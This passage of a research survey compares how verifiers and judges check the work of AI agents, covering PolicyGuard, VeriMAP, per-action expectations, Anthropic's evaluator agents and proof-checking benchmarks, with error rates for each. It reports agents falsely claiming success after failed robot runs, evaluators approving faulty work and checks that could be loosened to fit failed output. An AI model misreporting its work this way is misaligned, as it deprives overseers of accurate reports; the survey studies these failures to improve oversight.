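| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 of 48 | 16 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 of 42 | 16 | 6 |
| GLM-4 Air | 24 of 48 | 24 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku | 4 of 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen-turbo | 4 of 33 | 28 | 25 |
| GLM-4 Flash | 4 of 48 | 41 | 29 |

The verifier caught most of the failures by weak agents but only two of 16 by DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most successful agent. Weak agents may fail more visibly, or the weaker models may be stricter as verifiers. Zhang and colleagues don't break down the false rejections by model, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The missing breakdown also makes the overall $d'$ of about 1.3 hard to interpret. If some verifiers reject almost everything from agents that usually fail, and others approve almost everything from agents that usually succeed, the combined rates look like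 discrimination even if each verifier discriminates poorly.

In a small airline trial, the verifier rejected 25 of 41 failures and 7 of 17 successes. It caught the same share of failures as in retail but rejected a much larger share of successes, though 17 successes are too few to be sure of that difference.

Rejecting a run at this point also doesn't undo a refund or cancellation that the agent has already made.

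### PolicyGuard: a verdict before each change

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) places a verifier between the agent and the database. The verifier runs whenever the agent tries to change data, for example by booking or cancelling a flight. It reads the policy, the proposed call and the conversation so far, including the results of earlier calls. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows or blocks the call. When it blocks a call, it tells the agent what is missing in one to three sentences. It does not check calls that only read data.

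One version of the verifier has only the policy. The other also has a checklist for each tool, which GPT-5.4 wrote in advance from the policy. Before a booking, for instance, the agent must have:

- obtained the customer's user ID
- searched for flights and shown the results
- offered travel insurance and received an answer
- obtained the customer's confirmation after listing all the details.

Kang and colleagues count 43 requirements in the airline policy, of which 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup, so code that inspects only a call's arguments can't check them. When the researchers removed the dialogue from the policy-only verifier's prompt, the agent completed none of its 104 attempts at tasks that required a change.

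The main test used the 50 airline tasks. The policy forbids what the customer wants in 24 of them, and the agent has to make a change in the other 26. The same model served as agent and verifier, and a task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. The table adds up the results for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Tasks solved in all four attempts | No verifier | Policy only | Policy and checklist |
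|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests (72) | 59 | 63 | 72 |
| Required changes (78) | 24 | 23 | 26 |
| All tasks (150) | 83 | 86 | 98 |

With the checklist, the agents handled every forbidden request correctly and completed slightly more of the required changes. With a verifier that was merely stricter, they would probably have completed fewer of those changes. The improvement over no verifier is statistically clear for the forbidden requests and overall, but not for the required changes.

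The individual verdicts are less tidy.

| Agent and verifier | Version | Blocked calls on forbidden requests | Blocked calls on required changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Policy only | 5 of 10 | 120 of 202 (59%) |
| GPT-5.4 | With checklist | 14 of 14 | 95 of 233 (41%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Policy only | 1 of 3 | 24 of 180 (13%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With checklist | 3 of 4 | 93 of 255 (36%) |
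| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Policy only | 17 of 25 | 77 of 226 (34%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | With checklist | 18 of 19 | 164 of 296 (55%) |

The last column gives an upper limit on the number of wrongly blocked calls, because Kang and colleagues classified calls by the type of task and didn't judge each one. If an agent tries to book a flight before the customer has confirmed, the verifier is right to block the call even though the task requires the booking. An agent that tries again after a block can also add several blocked calls to the total.

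For GPT-5.4, the checklist version blocked more of the violations and fewer of the other calls, so it wasn't just stricter. For the other two models, it blocked more of both. The agents still completed about as many of the required changes, since they could usually fix the problem and try again.

### How much the checklist itself contributes

Both versions have the same policy and the same conversation, so comparing them is close to a direct test of an explicit criterion. The difference is fairly small. The checklist version solved five more airline tasks than the policy-only version with GPT-5.4, two more with Sonnet and five more with Gemini. Only the GPT-5.4 difference is larger than chance would easily explain.

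The checklist version's advantage over the policy-only verifier varied across other tests. With GPT-5.4, the policy-only verifier reduced the number of solved tasks by six out of 114 in retail and five out of 114 in telecom. The checklist version solved one more task in each domain than the agent alone, so most of its advantage there came from avoiding those losses. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini as both agent and verifier, both versions raised the number of solved airline tasks from 10 to 18. The two versions were also within one task of each other when the researchers added false claims to the forbidden requests, such as that a supervisor had already approved the change.

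Another important difference between the prompts is how they treat unmet requirements. According to the appendix, the policy-only prompt keeps a strict rule that any unmet requirement forces a block. In the checklist prompt, the items are a guide, and one unmet item doesn't always justify a block. Kang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with a third prompt that had the checklist and the strict rule but not the policy.

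| Version, with GPT-5.4 | Calls blocked | Attempts at required changes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only, strict rule | 59% | 26% |
| Checklist only, strict rule | 60% | 29% |
| Policy and checklist, flexible rule | 44% | 44% |

Kang and colleagues credit the improvement in the last row to the policy text, which they say helps the verifier see when a checklist item doesn't apply. But the policy-only version blocked just as many calls as the checklist-only version, so the flexible rule may explain much of the drop in blocked calls. The checklist seems to be what helps the verifier catch violations, since both versions with it caught all of them.

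The checklist helped more when a separate verifier applied it. The GPT-5.4 agent solved 23 of the 50 tasks without any check, 25 when it reviewed its own proposed calls with the same policy and checklist, and 29 with the separate verifier.

The checklist has the faults that Rosset and colleagues found in machine-written rubrics. Kang and colleagues compared it with the policy by hand and found that it fully covered 34 of the 43 requirements, partly covered eight and omitted one. Five of its 48 items were stricter than the policy, and it listed three free bags for some customers instead of four.

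Verifiers can also apply a sound checklist item too literally. In one task, the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead". Gemini blocked the call because the answer was not exactly the word "yes". The agent solved this task in all four attempts without a verifier, but in one of four with the checklist.

The checklist version let through two invalid calls on the forbidden requests. In one case, the agent had stated that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference. In the other, it had stated that a certain flight existed. The verifier accepted both statements without evidence from the database. The booking system refused both calls, so they did no damage.

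### How many actions to judge at once

PolicyGuard needs a separate model call for every change, which added 13 to 45 seconds per task. Judging several planned actions together would require fewer calls. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) measured how judging actions together affects a verifier's errors.

The experiment started with correct plans for AppWorld tasks and for retail tasks in the style of τ²-bench. Each test case had two versions of a plan that differed in a single action. One had the correct action, and the other had a wrong one that the database would accept, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer hadn't asked for. The verifier judged each version separately, seeing the last one, two, three, five or eight actions. The action that differed always came last, so only the number of actions before it changed.

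The criterion stayed the same at every length. Each change had to refer to orders and items that earlier results had identified, do exactly what the goal asked, and fit with the other actions. The prompt also told the verifier to name a specific fault before rejecting anything and not to treat a missing result as evidence of an error.

The table shows the retail results for the study's main verifier and for the judge that did best on single actions.

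| Actions per verdict | Llama 3.3 70B: errors caught | Correct plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: errors caught | Correct plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% | 99% | 3% |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 100% | 19% |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 100% | 32% |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | 100% | 74% |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Llama caught more errors with longer units, but at eight actions per unit it rejected almost everything, so catching more errors didn't make it a better verifier. All six judges, which also included GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two Qwen models, separated correct from wrong plans best with units of one or two actions. There were only 31 correct retail plans, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern is too strong to be chance. On AppWorld, which had 200 correct plans, Opus 4.8 rejected 31% of them at one action per unit and 70% at eight.

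The main cause seems to be missing information. None of the actions in a planned batch has run yet, so the verifier must judge a change without seeing the result of the lookup it depends on. When Han and colleagues restored those results for Llama, its rejections of correct eight-action retail plans fell from 94% to 29%. Adding meaningless text of similar length had no such effect. On AppWorld, restoring the results removed only about a third of the increase.

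The judges increasingly rejected correct plans because something was unavailable or unverifiable, despite an explicit instruction not to treat a missing result as a fault. A criterion can't make up for evidence that the verifier doesn't have, and telling the verifier to ignore the missing evidence didn't work either.

These results apply to actions that haven't run yet. A verifier that reads a finished run has all the results of its actions, so the study doesn't show that checks after the run have the same problem. The study does support PolicyGuard's approach, in which the verifier judges one call at a time and sees everything that earlier calls returned.

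### Longer accounts of the agent's work

Text that describes the agent's work can also make a verifier reject more often. *Beyond Accuracy* had five models review restaurant recommendations against explicit requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation was either correct or violated one requirement, and when it violated one, the evidence included a customer review that showed the violation. The researchers varied the account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation, from no account to eight steps in which the assistant claimed to have verified every requirement.

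The reviewers caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail, but they rejected 60% of the correct ones with the longest account, up from 39% with no account. In the convention used here, $c$ rose from 0.94 to 1.58 while $d'$ stayed between 2.3 and 2.7. This fits a change of threshold, but $d'$ is imprecise when a verifier catches nearly every error. The increase in rejections was concentrated in three open-weight models. Qwen3-Next 80B's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from 22% to 30%.

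Much of the problem arose because the customer reviews didn't say which restaurant they were about. About 60% of the wrongful rejections included the objection that the restaurant was unidentified. When the researchers labelled each review with its restaurant, that objection disappeared. With the longest account, wrongful rejections fell from 96% to 65% for Qwen3-Next, from 75% to 54% for MiniMax M2.5 and from 58% to 30% for Gemma 3 27B.

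Even after the labelling, these three models rejected more correct work when given longer accounts. Gemma's rate of wrongful rejection, for example, rose from 5% with no account to 30% with the longest. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the model treated a requirement as violated because no review confirmed it.

This seems to contradict Cai and colleagues' finding that plausible explanations make judges more lenient, and Advani's finding that confident endings do the same. The instructions may explain the difference. The restaurant reviewers were given a list of requirements and told to verify every claim against the evidence, so a longer account gave them more claims to check. Advani asked only whether the agent had completed the task. A study that varied both the instructions and the account would test this explanation, but none has done so yet.

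## Pass conditions written before each subtask begins

PolicyGuard applies the same checklist to every booking, but other systems write a new pass condition for each subtask before an agent starts it. In VeriMAP, the best documented of these, a planner attaches checks to every subtask. VeriMAP solved more tasks than a similar system with a generic verifier, but on four of five benchmarks it kept most of that lead even when it ignored the verdicts. On the harder programming benchmark, the checks rejected correct programs about as often as wrong ones.

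A verifier that has already seen the result can adjust its standard to fit, so Self-Grounded Verification has the model write its prior before it sees the run. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that order also matters when an agent decides whether to revise its draft after a user complains. When the agent wrote a checklist of the draft's claims before reading the complaint, it wrongly reversed good drafts less than a quarter as often, and the share of drafts that passed after the review rose by 31 percentage points. Writing the same checklist after reading the complaint produced less than a quarter of that gain, because the agent tended to write a weaker record that agreed with the critic. These agents were revising their own work, not verifying someone else's, but the result suggests that a model can shift its standard towards whatever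 it has just read, including an argument for rejection.

In some designs, whoever writes the criteria does so without seeing the work. *SciHorizon-eLab* (2026) turns laboratory protocols into simulated tasks. One agent writes the program that carries out the protocol, and another writes a success condition for each step from the protocol alone, without access to the program. In *AgentCue* (2026), a reviewer of a code change reads the original code and writes one to three falsifiable questions before opening the change. The change passes only if the reviewer resolves every question and at least one test succeeds. If the evidence is inconclusive, the verdict is "unresolved". Hidden tests alone determine the study's final scores, so those scores don't measure how accurate the reviews were.

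### How VeriMAP works

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, a system for tasks that several agents solve together. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 plans and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini does everything else.

1. **Plan.** The planner splits the task into subtasks and records which ones need the results of others. Each subtask has an instruction, named inputs and named outputs.
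2. **Checks.** As part of the plan, the planner writes several checks for each subtask. A check is either a short Python program or a plain-language instruction to a judging model, for example to make sure that a summary mentions the charges in a court case.
3. **Work.** An executor carries out one subtask. It sees the instruction and the earlier results it needs, but not the overall task.
4. **Verdict.** The verifier runs every check, and the subtask fails if any check fails. The executor then receives the error message or the judging model's explanation.
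5. **Retry or replan.** If a subtask keeps failing after several attempts, the planner reads the record of the failure and writes a new plan with new checks. Work restarts from the beginning, with a limit of five rounds.

From the second plan on, the planner has seen the work that failed, so it could loosen the checks to fit that work. Xu and colleagues don't report testing for this.

One competition problem in their study asks whether there is a real number $x$ that never solves the following equation, whatever the value of $a$:

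$$(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0.$$

Solving for $a$ gives

$$a = -\frac{x^4+x^3-2x^2}{x^4-3x^2-4}.$$

The denominator is zero at $x = 2$ and at $x = -2$, and the executor gave both numbers as answers. But the numerator is also zero at $-2$. Substituting $x = -2$ into the original equation makes everything cancel, so $-2$ solves it for every $a$. At $x = 2$ the equation becomes $16 = 0$, so 2 is the only correct answer.

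A generic verifier approved the wrong answer to the third subtask when its only context was the second subtask's result. VeriMAP's planner had arranged for the third subtask to receive the first one's result too, and had written a Python check on the symbols left in an expression. The executor made the same mistake, failed the check, and corrected its answer on the next attempt. VeriMAP had both more evidence and a better criterion, so we can't tell from this example which of the two led it to reject the wrong answer.

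### Better plans or better checking?

The generic verifier in this study is a language model that has the same tools as the executor and judges its output only against the subtask's instruction. The table compares this verifier with VeriMAP on questions that require several news articles (MultiHopRAG), programming (HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (Olympiads). In the single-pass versions, output goes on to the next subtask even if it fails verification, without any retries or replanning.

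| Tasks solved | Plan, no verifier | Generic verifier, single pass | Generic verifier, full | VeriMAP, single pass | VeriMAP, full | One GPT-4.1 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 67.0% | 73.2% | 77.6% | 75.4% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
| HumanEval | 78.9% | 86.5% | 89.0% | 91.2% | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 28.4% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
| GSM8K | 57.2% | 82.0% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
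| Olympiads | 21.4% | 23.6% | 29.0% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |

On Olympiads, the full VeriMAP solved 12 percentage points more tasks than the full system with the generic verifier. The single-pass versions, where no verdict could have prevented an error, already differed by eight points. On HumanEval, GSM8K and MultiHopRAG, the single-pass lead was nearly as large as the full lead, or larger. The most likely explanation is that a planner that has to write checks also defines the subtasks more precisely. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about the competition problem. VeriMAP's structured outputs may also help.

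BigCodeBench-Hard is the exception. Acting on the verdicts raised VeriMAP's score there by more than nine points, or seven of the 74 tasks, but did not raise the score of the system with the generic verifier. VeriMAP also made about twice as many attempts.

VeriMAP's lead over a single GPT-4.1 agent is less impressive. It is 9.8 points on MultiHopRAG, but only three tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard and 0.4 points on Olympiads. With OpenAI's o3 as both VeriMAP's planner and the single agent, the Olympiads lead grows to 9.8 points.

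Whether the checks are written in code or plain language seems to matter. On BigCodeBench-Hard, VeriMAP ran about 14 Python checks and two plain-language checks per task, and it beat the generic verifier by 10 to 12 points with all three planners that Xu and colleagues tried. On MultiHopRAG, where nearly all the checks were in plain language, VeriMAP was level with the generic verifier when GPT-4.1 planned, but 10 points behind with o3 and 14 behind with Claude Sonnet 4.

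### What the checks let through

Xu and colleagues report that VeriMAP generally has fewer false positives than the generic verifier. On GSM8K, for example, false positives fall from 12.8% to 6.4%. But these percentages appear to be shares of all tasks, so they can fall because the system gives fewer wrong answers, even if the verifier is no better at catching them.

Calculating the false-approval rate defined in the first section requires dividing the published error figures by the share of answers that are wrong. It isn't clear whether those figures come from the full systems or the single-pass ones, so the table gives a range where the two readings differ. For the generic verifier on HumanEval, only the single-pass reading is possible, because the full system gave fewer wrong answers than the reported number of false approvals.

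| | Generic verifier: wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | VeriMAP: wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 100% | 0% | 33–39% | 53–70% |
| HumanEval | 100% | 1% | 24–35% | 20% |
| MultiHopRAG | 70–84% | 18–19% | 86–97% | 6% |
| GSM8K | 71–98% | 2% | 59–100% | under 1% |
| Olympiads | 86–92% | 5–6% | 81–94% | 2–3% |

On BigCodeBench-Hard, the generic verifier approved everything. VeriMAP's checks rejected 61% to 67% of the incorrect programs, but also 53% to 70% of the correct ones. Its $d'$ is close to zero on either reading, so the checks were much stricter but hardly better at separating correct programs from incorrect ones. Requiring every check to pass probably contributed, since one faulty check is enough to reject a correct program. The retries may still have helped if the error messages pointed to real faults.

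The checks distinguished correct programs from wrong ones on HumanEval, with a $d'$ of about 1.2 to 1.5, but this estimate comes from only about ten wrong programs. On MultiHopRAG and the two mathematics benchmarks, VeriMAP still approved most of the wrong answers.

If the figures describe the full systems, they make both verifiers look worse than they are at judging a single output. An output that fails gets another attempt, so the wrong answers left at the end are mostly ones that passed. Those are still the wrong answers that matter to a user.

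### A bad plan can pass every check

A planner that misunderstands the task can write checks that fit its misunderstanding. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, show how this happens in a pilot study with an eight-billion-parameter model. One question asks for the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The planner wrote four subtasks:

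1. Find the region where Esparza was born. The agent correctly found Guadalajara, in Mexico.
2. Find the navigator father of the person whose name is associated with that region. The agent returned Giovanni Battista Caviglia, which is wrong.
3. Find the explorer of the east coast of "the region in the result of subtask 2". That result was a person, not a region, and the agent returned James Cook.
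4. Find the navigator named in the previous result. The agent searched until its budget ran out.

The first three results passed every step check. Each was a non-empty answer of the expected type and appeared in a paragraph the agent had retrieved. But the third subtask made no sense, and no step check compared one subtask with another. Afoud and Wu propose such a check but didn't build it.

In their pilot, adding a planner to the checks cut the agent's correct answers from eight of ten to one. The ten were only five distinct questions, each asked twice. A model judge that reviewed the plans rejected all five, often because a plan didn't guarantee that two people were the same person. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so rewriting the plan could not satisfy that objection.

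*RUIBench* (2026) reports that coding agents controlling robots often claimed success after failed runs. Software feedback on which individual actions had failed reduced the share of failed runs that ended with such a claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries of failed actions lowered it to 75%, but the robot didn't complete more tasks. A robot can perform every action without error and still not do what the user asked.

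### The comparison that is missing

The most direct test of a step criterion would have the same verifier judge recorded steps with trusted labels, with and without a criterion written for each step, and count false approvals and false rejections. No one seems to have published such an experiment. VeriMAP comes fairly close, but its two verifiers judged different outputs from different plans. PolicyGuard's comparison also comes close, but its checklists cover tools rather than individual steps, and the blocking rule changed as well.

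Two studies removed criteria when verifying whole tasks. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes a verifier for each task without a reference answer. Removing the part that supplies the domain's rules lowered the system's score for agreement with the correct labels from 0.79 to 0.47 on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. It made no difference on SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in real software. The customer-service tasks depend on rules that the tasks don't state. This suggests that a criterion helps most when it gives the verifier information it otherwise lacks.

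General criteria seem to help less. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) judges a coding agent's success by three criteria: whether the run meets the requirements, whether the output has the expected format, and whether the logs are free of errors. A verifier using all three was accurate 78.3% of the time, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one alone.

### Stating the expected result before each action

The smallest unit a model can write a criterion for is a single action. In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) had an agent plan up to five actions at once and write a short expectation for each, such as "The robot picks up a pear from the left counter". After each action, a verifier compares the expectation with what the environment returned. If they match, the next action runs; otherwise, the agent discards the rest of the batch and plans again. The agent writes no expectations for actions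 that only look for information, because it can't predict their results.

In the pear example, the next image showed that the robot had picked up nothing. An agent without expectations drove to the sofa anyway and tried to put down a pear it wasn't holding, while the agent with expectations stopped and replanned.

The method is meant to save money. An agent that plans one action at a time sees each result before choosing the next action, but it needs a model call for every action. Planning in batches with expectations used 29% to 35% fewer tokens, weighted by price, and solved about as many tasks. Batches without expectations cost even less but lowered the score, for instance from 67 to 57 out of 100 on EB-Habitat, a benchmark with a simulated household robot. In one test on text-only household tasks, the agent did just as well without expectations if it stopped after every action that changed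 something, but it used about a third more tokens than with expectations.

The verifier's accuracy in judging expectations depended on what it had to look at. In text environments, Zhu and colleagues used a small language model to measure how close the expectation and the observation were in meaning. Checked against 300 hand-labelled pairs per benchmark, this method made no errors on one benchmark and few on the other. A typical expectation in these environments is that the oven is now closed, and the environment replies in almost the same words.

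On EB-Habitat, a multimodal model had to judge from an image. Zhu and colleagues divided 300 cases by whether the action itself had run:

| | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| Easy: the action failed and changed nothing | 202 of 232 (87%) |
| Hard: the action ran, and the verifier had to interpret its effect | 44 of 68 (65%) |

The reported precision and recall for the same cases are 89.38% and 87.07%. These fit the counts exactly if a mismatch counts as a positive, every easy case was a mismatch and every hard case was a match. In that case, the verifier approved 30 of the 232 failed actions (13%) and rejected 24 of the 68 successful ones (35%). Its $d'$ would be about 1.5 and its $c$ about 0.4, so it leaned towards rejection. The verifier had a short, specific criterion in every case, but it often couldn't tell from the image that the criterion had been met.

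This kind of error has a long history in robotics. *Grounding Classical Task Planners via Vision-Language Models* (2023) took each action's expected effects from a hand-written description of the robot's world and asked a vision model about them one by one. After the robot picked up an apple, the model could answer yes both when asked whether the apple was in the robot's hand and when asked whether it was on the table. In *RUIBench*, most false claims of success came from agents that had already received images showing the failure. A fresh judge shown only those final images recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. The judge for Codex used the same underlying model as the agent.

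Some tests of expectations cover only the easy case. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) trained an agent for graphical interfaces to state an expectation with every action and check it afterwards. Its robustness test assumes that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged, so it doesn't measure how the agent copes when a click opens the wrong page or an application crashes.

A verifier that knows what to expect might even see it when it isn't there. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), a model describes how the screen changed after each action. Telling it the action the agent had intended, instead of the one the computer had carried out, lowered performance by 1.4%. The paper suggests that the model looked for the expected outcome instead of what had changed. The drop is small enough that it could be chance, but a verifier can guard against this problem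 by describing the result before it reads the expectation.

Zhu and colleagues point out that their method can pass an action that has the expected effect but is still the wrong thing to do, and that it can't undo an action because the check runs afterwards. For example, if the agent in the first section expects its click to open a page for a two-metre cable, and it does, the action passes even though a cheaper cable exists.

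### Anthropic's sprint contracts

In March 2026 Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, described a system of three agents that builds web applications and, as software teams often do, settles what "done" means before starting work. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator writes the code in stages called sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator clicks through the running application and decides whether each sprint passes.

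Rajasekaran found that Claude was a poor tester without further instructions. In early runs, the evaluator identified real problems, then concluded they weren't serious and approved the work, much like the verifier in the red-blanket case. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs.

The finished system had several defences against this:

- **A contract.** Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. The contract for one sprint, which covered the level editor of a game-making application, had 27 criteria.
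- **Hard thresholds.** The evaluator graded each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its threshold, the sprint failed, so a good overall impression couldn't outweigh a serious fault.
- **Tuning.** Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that a person would have disagreed with, and changed its prompt. This took several rounds.

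A single agent and the three-agent system received the same one-sentence request for a game maker. In the single agent's version, the game didn't respond to the player's input. The three agents produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, though one level contained a wall too high to jump. Their run cost over 20 times as much. Even after tuning, the evaluator missed bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tested.

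The account gives no error rates, so we can't tell whether the evaluator became better at finding faults or only stricter. The three-agent system also had a much longer specification, a visual style guide and more computing time than the single agent, and no test removed only the contracts. In earlier experiments on web design, giving the criteria to the generator improved its first draft, before any feedback from the evaluator. VeriMAP's single-pass results also suggest that a criterion written in advance can improve the work itself, whether or not it helps the verifier.

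With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran kept the planner and the evaluator but removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the whole application at the end of the build. When the system built a music-production program, the evaluator's first review found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, although the specification required it. A later review found that the record button didn't record anything. So an evaluator with a good specification can find serious faults without a contract for each stage. Rajasekaran thinks an evaluator is worth its cost only for tasks that the generator can't do reliably alone. Those tasks change with each new model, so developers would have to test again whether an evaluator is worthwhile.

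### When the worker helps to write the criteria

It was convenient for Anthropic's generator to write the contract because it had the most information about what it was going to build. But it could also propose tests that are easy to pass, or leave out a requirement it has misunderstood. The evaluator's review is meant to prevent this by comparing the proposal with the planner's independent specification. But the generator and evaluator both run on Claude, so they may misread the specification in the same way. Rajasekaran doesn't report how often the evaluator objected to a proposal, or how often it missed a bug because the contract didn't cover it.

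The evidence is better for agents that choose all their own checks. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that work through a command line. For each run, they found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state and ran the benchmark's official tests on it. They then compared the results with those of the agent's own checks.

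The agents almost always checked their work. Their checks found an error in 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the correct ones, which gives a false-approval rate of nearly 39% and a $d'$ of about 1.6. Only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. The checks still had some value, since 93% of the errors they reported were real. Language models judged where each solution was complete and what the checks had concluded, so the figures depend partly on those judgements.

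An agent that tests its own work may repeat its own assumptions. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a search pattern for dates in a log file. It tested the pattern and declared the task finished. A separate critic then tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed it. The agent corrected the pattern and passed the official tests.

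In experiments with seven coding models, a separate critic raised the success rate by 6 to 10 points on command-line tasks and by 4 to 7 points on software repairs. Asking the agent to recheck its own work before finishing raised it by at most about 6 points on either, and the versions of this self-check with the largest gains also cost much more.

Zhang and colleagues also compared a critic that took its checks from the task's requirements alone with one that also used the worker's assumptions and claims. On command-line tasks, the version without the claims did about one point better. On software repairs, it did 1.5 points better when the critic saw only the changes to the code, and 2.2 points worse when the critic saw the whole run. Differences this small and inconsistent don't favour either version. The study reports only how many tasks the agents solved, so the claims could have made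 the critic more lenient without this showing in the results.

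## Mathematical proofs: judging each step against a general standard or a marking scheme

Nobody seems to have tested step criteria on recorded agent steps with trusted labels, but research on mathematical proofs comes close. An expert can label every step of a proof as valid or not. The verifier also has nearly all the evidence it needs on the page, so missing database records or unclear screenshots can't explain a wrong verdict. Usually the verifier judges every step by the same criterion, whether it is valid. In some studies it also receives a marking scheme, which lists what a proof for a particular problem has to contain.

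### One standard for every step

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps and marked 1,080 correct and 780 wrong.

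A step that rests on an earlier error counts as wrong even if its own reasoning is sound. If step 1 states that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps count as wrong. A verifier that misses the first error will probably also approve the steps built on it, so the false-approval rate for steps doesn't measure how often the verifier misses a new error.

The table shows how some of the 29 verifiers did on single steps. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

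| Verifier | TPR | TNR | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 2.4 | −0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 2.0 | −0.20 |
| o3 | 95% | 62% | 2.0 | −0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 1.8 | −1.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 1.0 | −1.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 0.9 | −1.71 |

The weakest verifiers approved almost everything. They were worse at telling wrong steps from correct ones and more inclined to approve. A proof passes only if the verifier approves every step, so catching one of several wrong steps is enough to reject it. Under this rule, GPT-5 approved 6% of the 158 flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the 42 correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 41% of the flawed proofs, and GPT-4.1 approved 80%.

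The wording of the criterion may explain some of the verifiers' leniency. The annotators had the official solutions and had to check that each step follows from the previous ones, that every condition of a cited theorem holds, and that the proof covers every case. The verifiers were prompted to check only whether a step's content was correct and "logically consistent" with what came before. A step that omits a case can be consistent with everything before it and still leave the proof incomplete. The verifier Seed-OSS-36B approved a step in which Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and ignored one, and another in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. Pandit and colleagues don't report trying a stricter wording, so it's unclear how many such errors it would have caught.

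### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A later study, *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used a stricter prompt that told verifiers to accept a claim only if the proof justifies it adequately. It tested newer models on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, without reference solutions. Experts had marked the fatal errors, which break the argument, and the recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. The verifiers had to explain their objections, and another model compared their explanations with the experts' comments.

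| Verifier | TPR | TNR, verdict only | TNR score, reasons included | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 79% | 73% | 55% | 1.4 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% | 1.3 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 65% | 51% | 0.8 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% | 1.5 | −0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% | 1.5 | −1.05 |

Counting only verdicts overstates a verifier's ability, because a verifier can reject a flawed proof for a bad reason. One proof in the set was supposed to show that the circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area. It showed that any shortest curve must be a circle but assumed that a shortest curve exists, which is a fatal gap. It also contained a minor sign error. A verifier that objected only to the sign would correctly reject the proof but miss the gap, and anyone who acted on its objection would fix the sign and leave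 the gap. The same verifier might also reject a sound proof over a similar minor error.

The scores that include reasons are averages of the points earned on each proof, with partial credit. A rejection that misses the main error earns half a point, and one that finds it but overlooks lesser errors earns three-quarters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score of the 11 models, 55.8%, and so could have found the main error in anywhere from 41% to 71% of the flawed proofs.

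Kong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is rejecting invalid proofs. That fits Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lean towards approval much as verifiers with agreement bias do on web tasks. But GPT-5.5 makes nearly as many errors in the other direction, rejecting valid proofs. In 94 of its 95 false rejections it was too strict, for example about steps that mathematicians conventionally omit. Measured by $d'$, the three models are about equally good at telling valid proofs from flawed ones, so the large differences in their TNRs mostly reflect different thresholds for approval.

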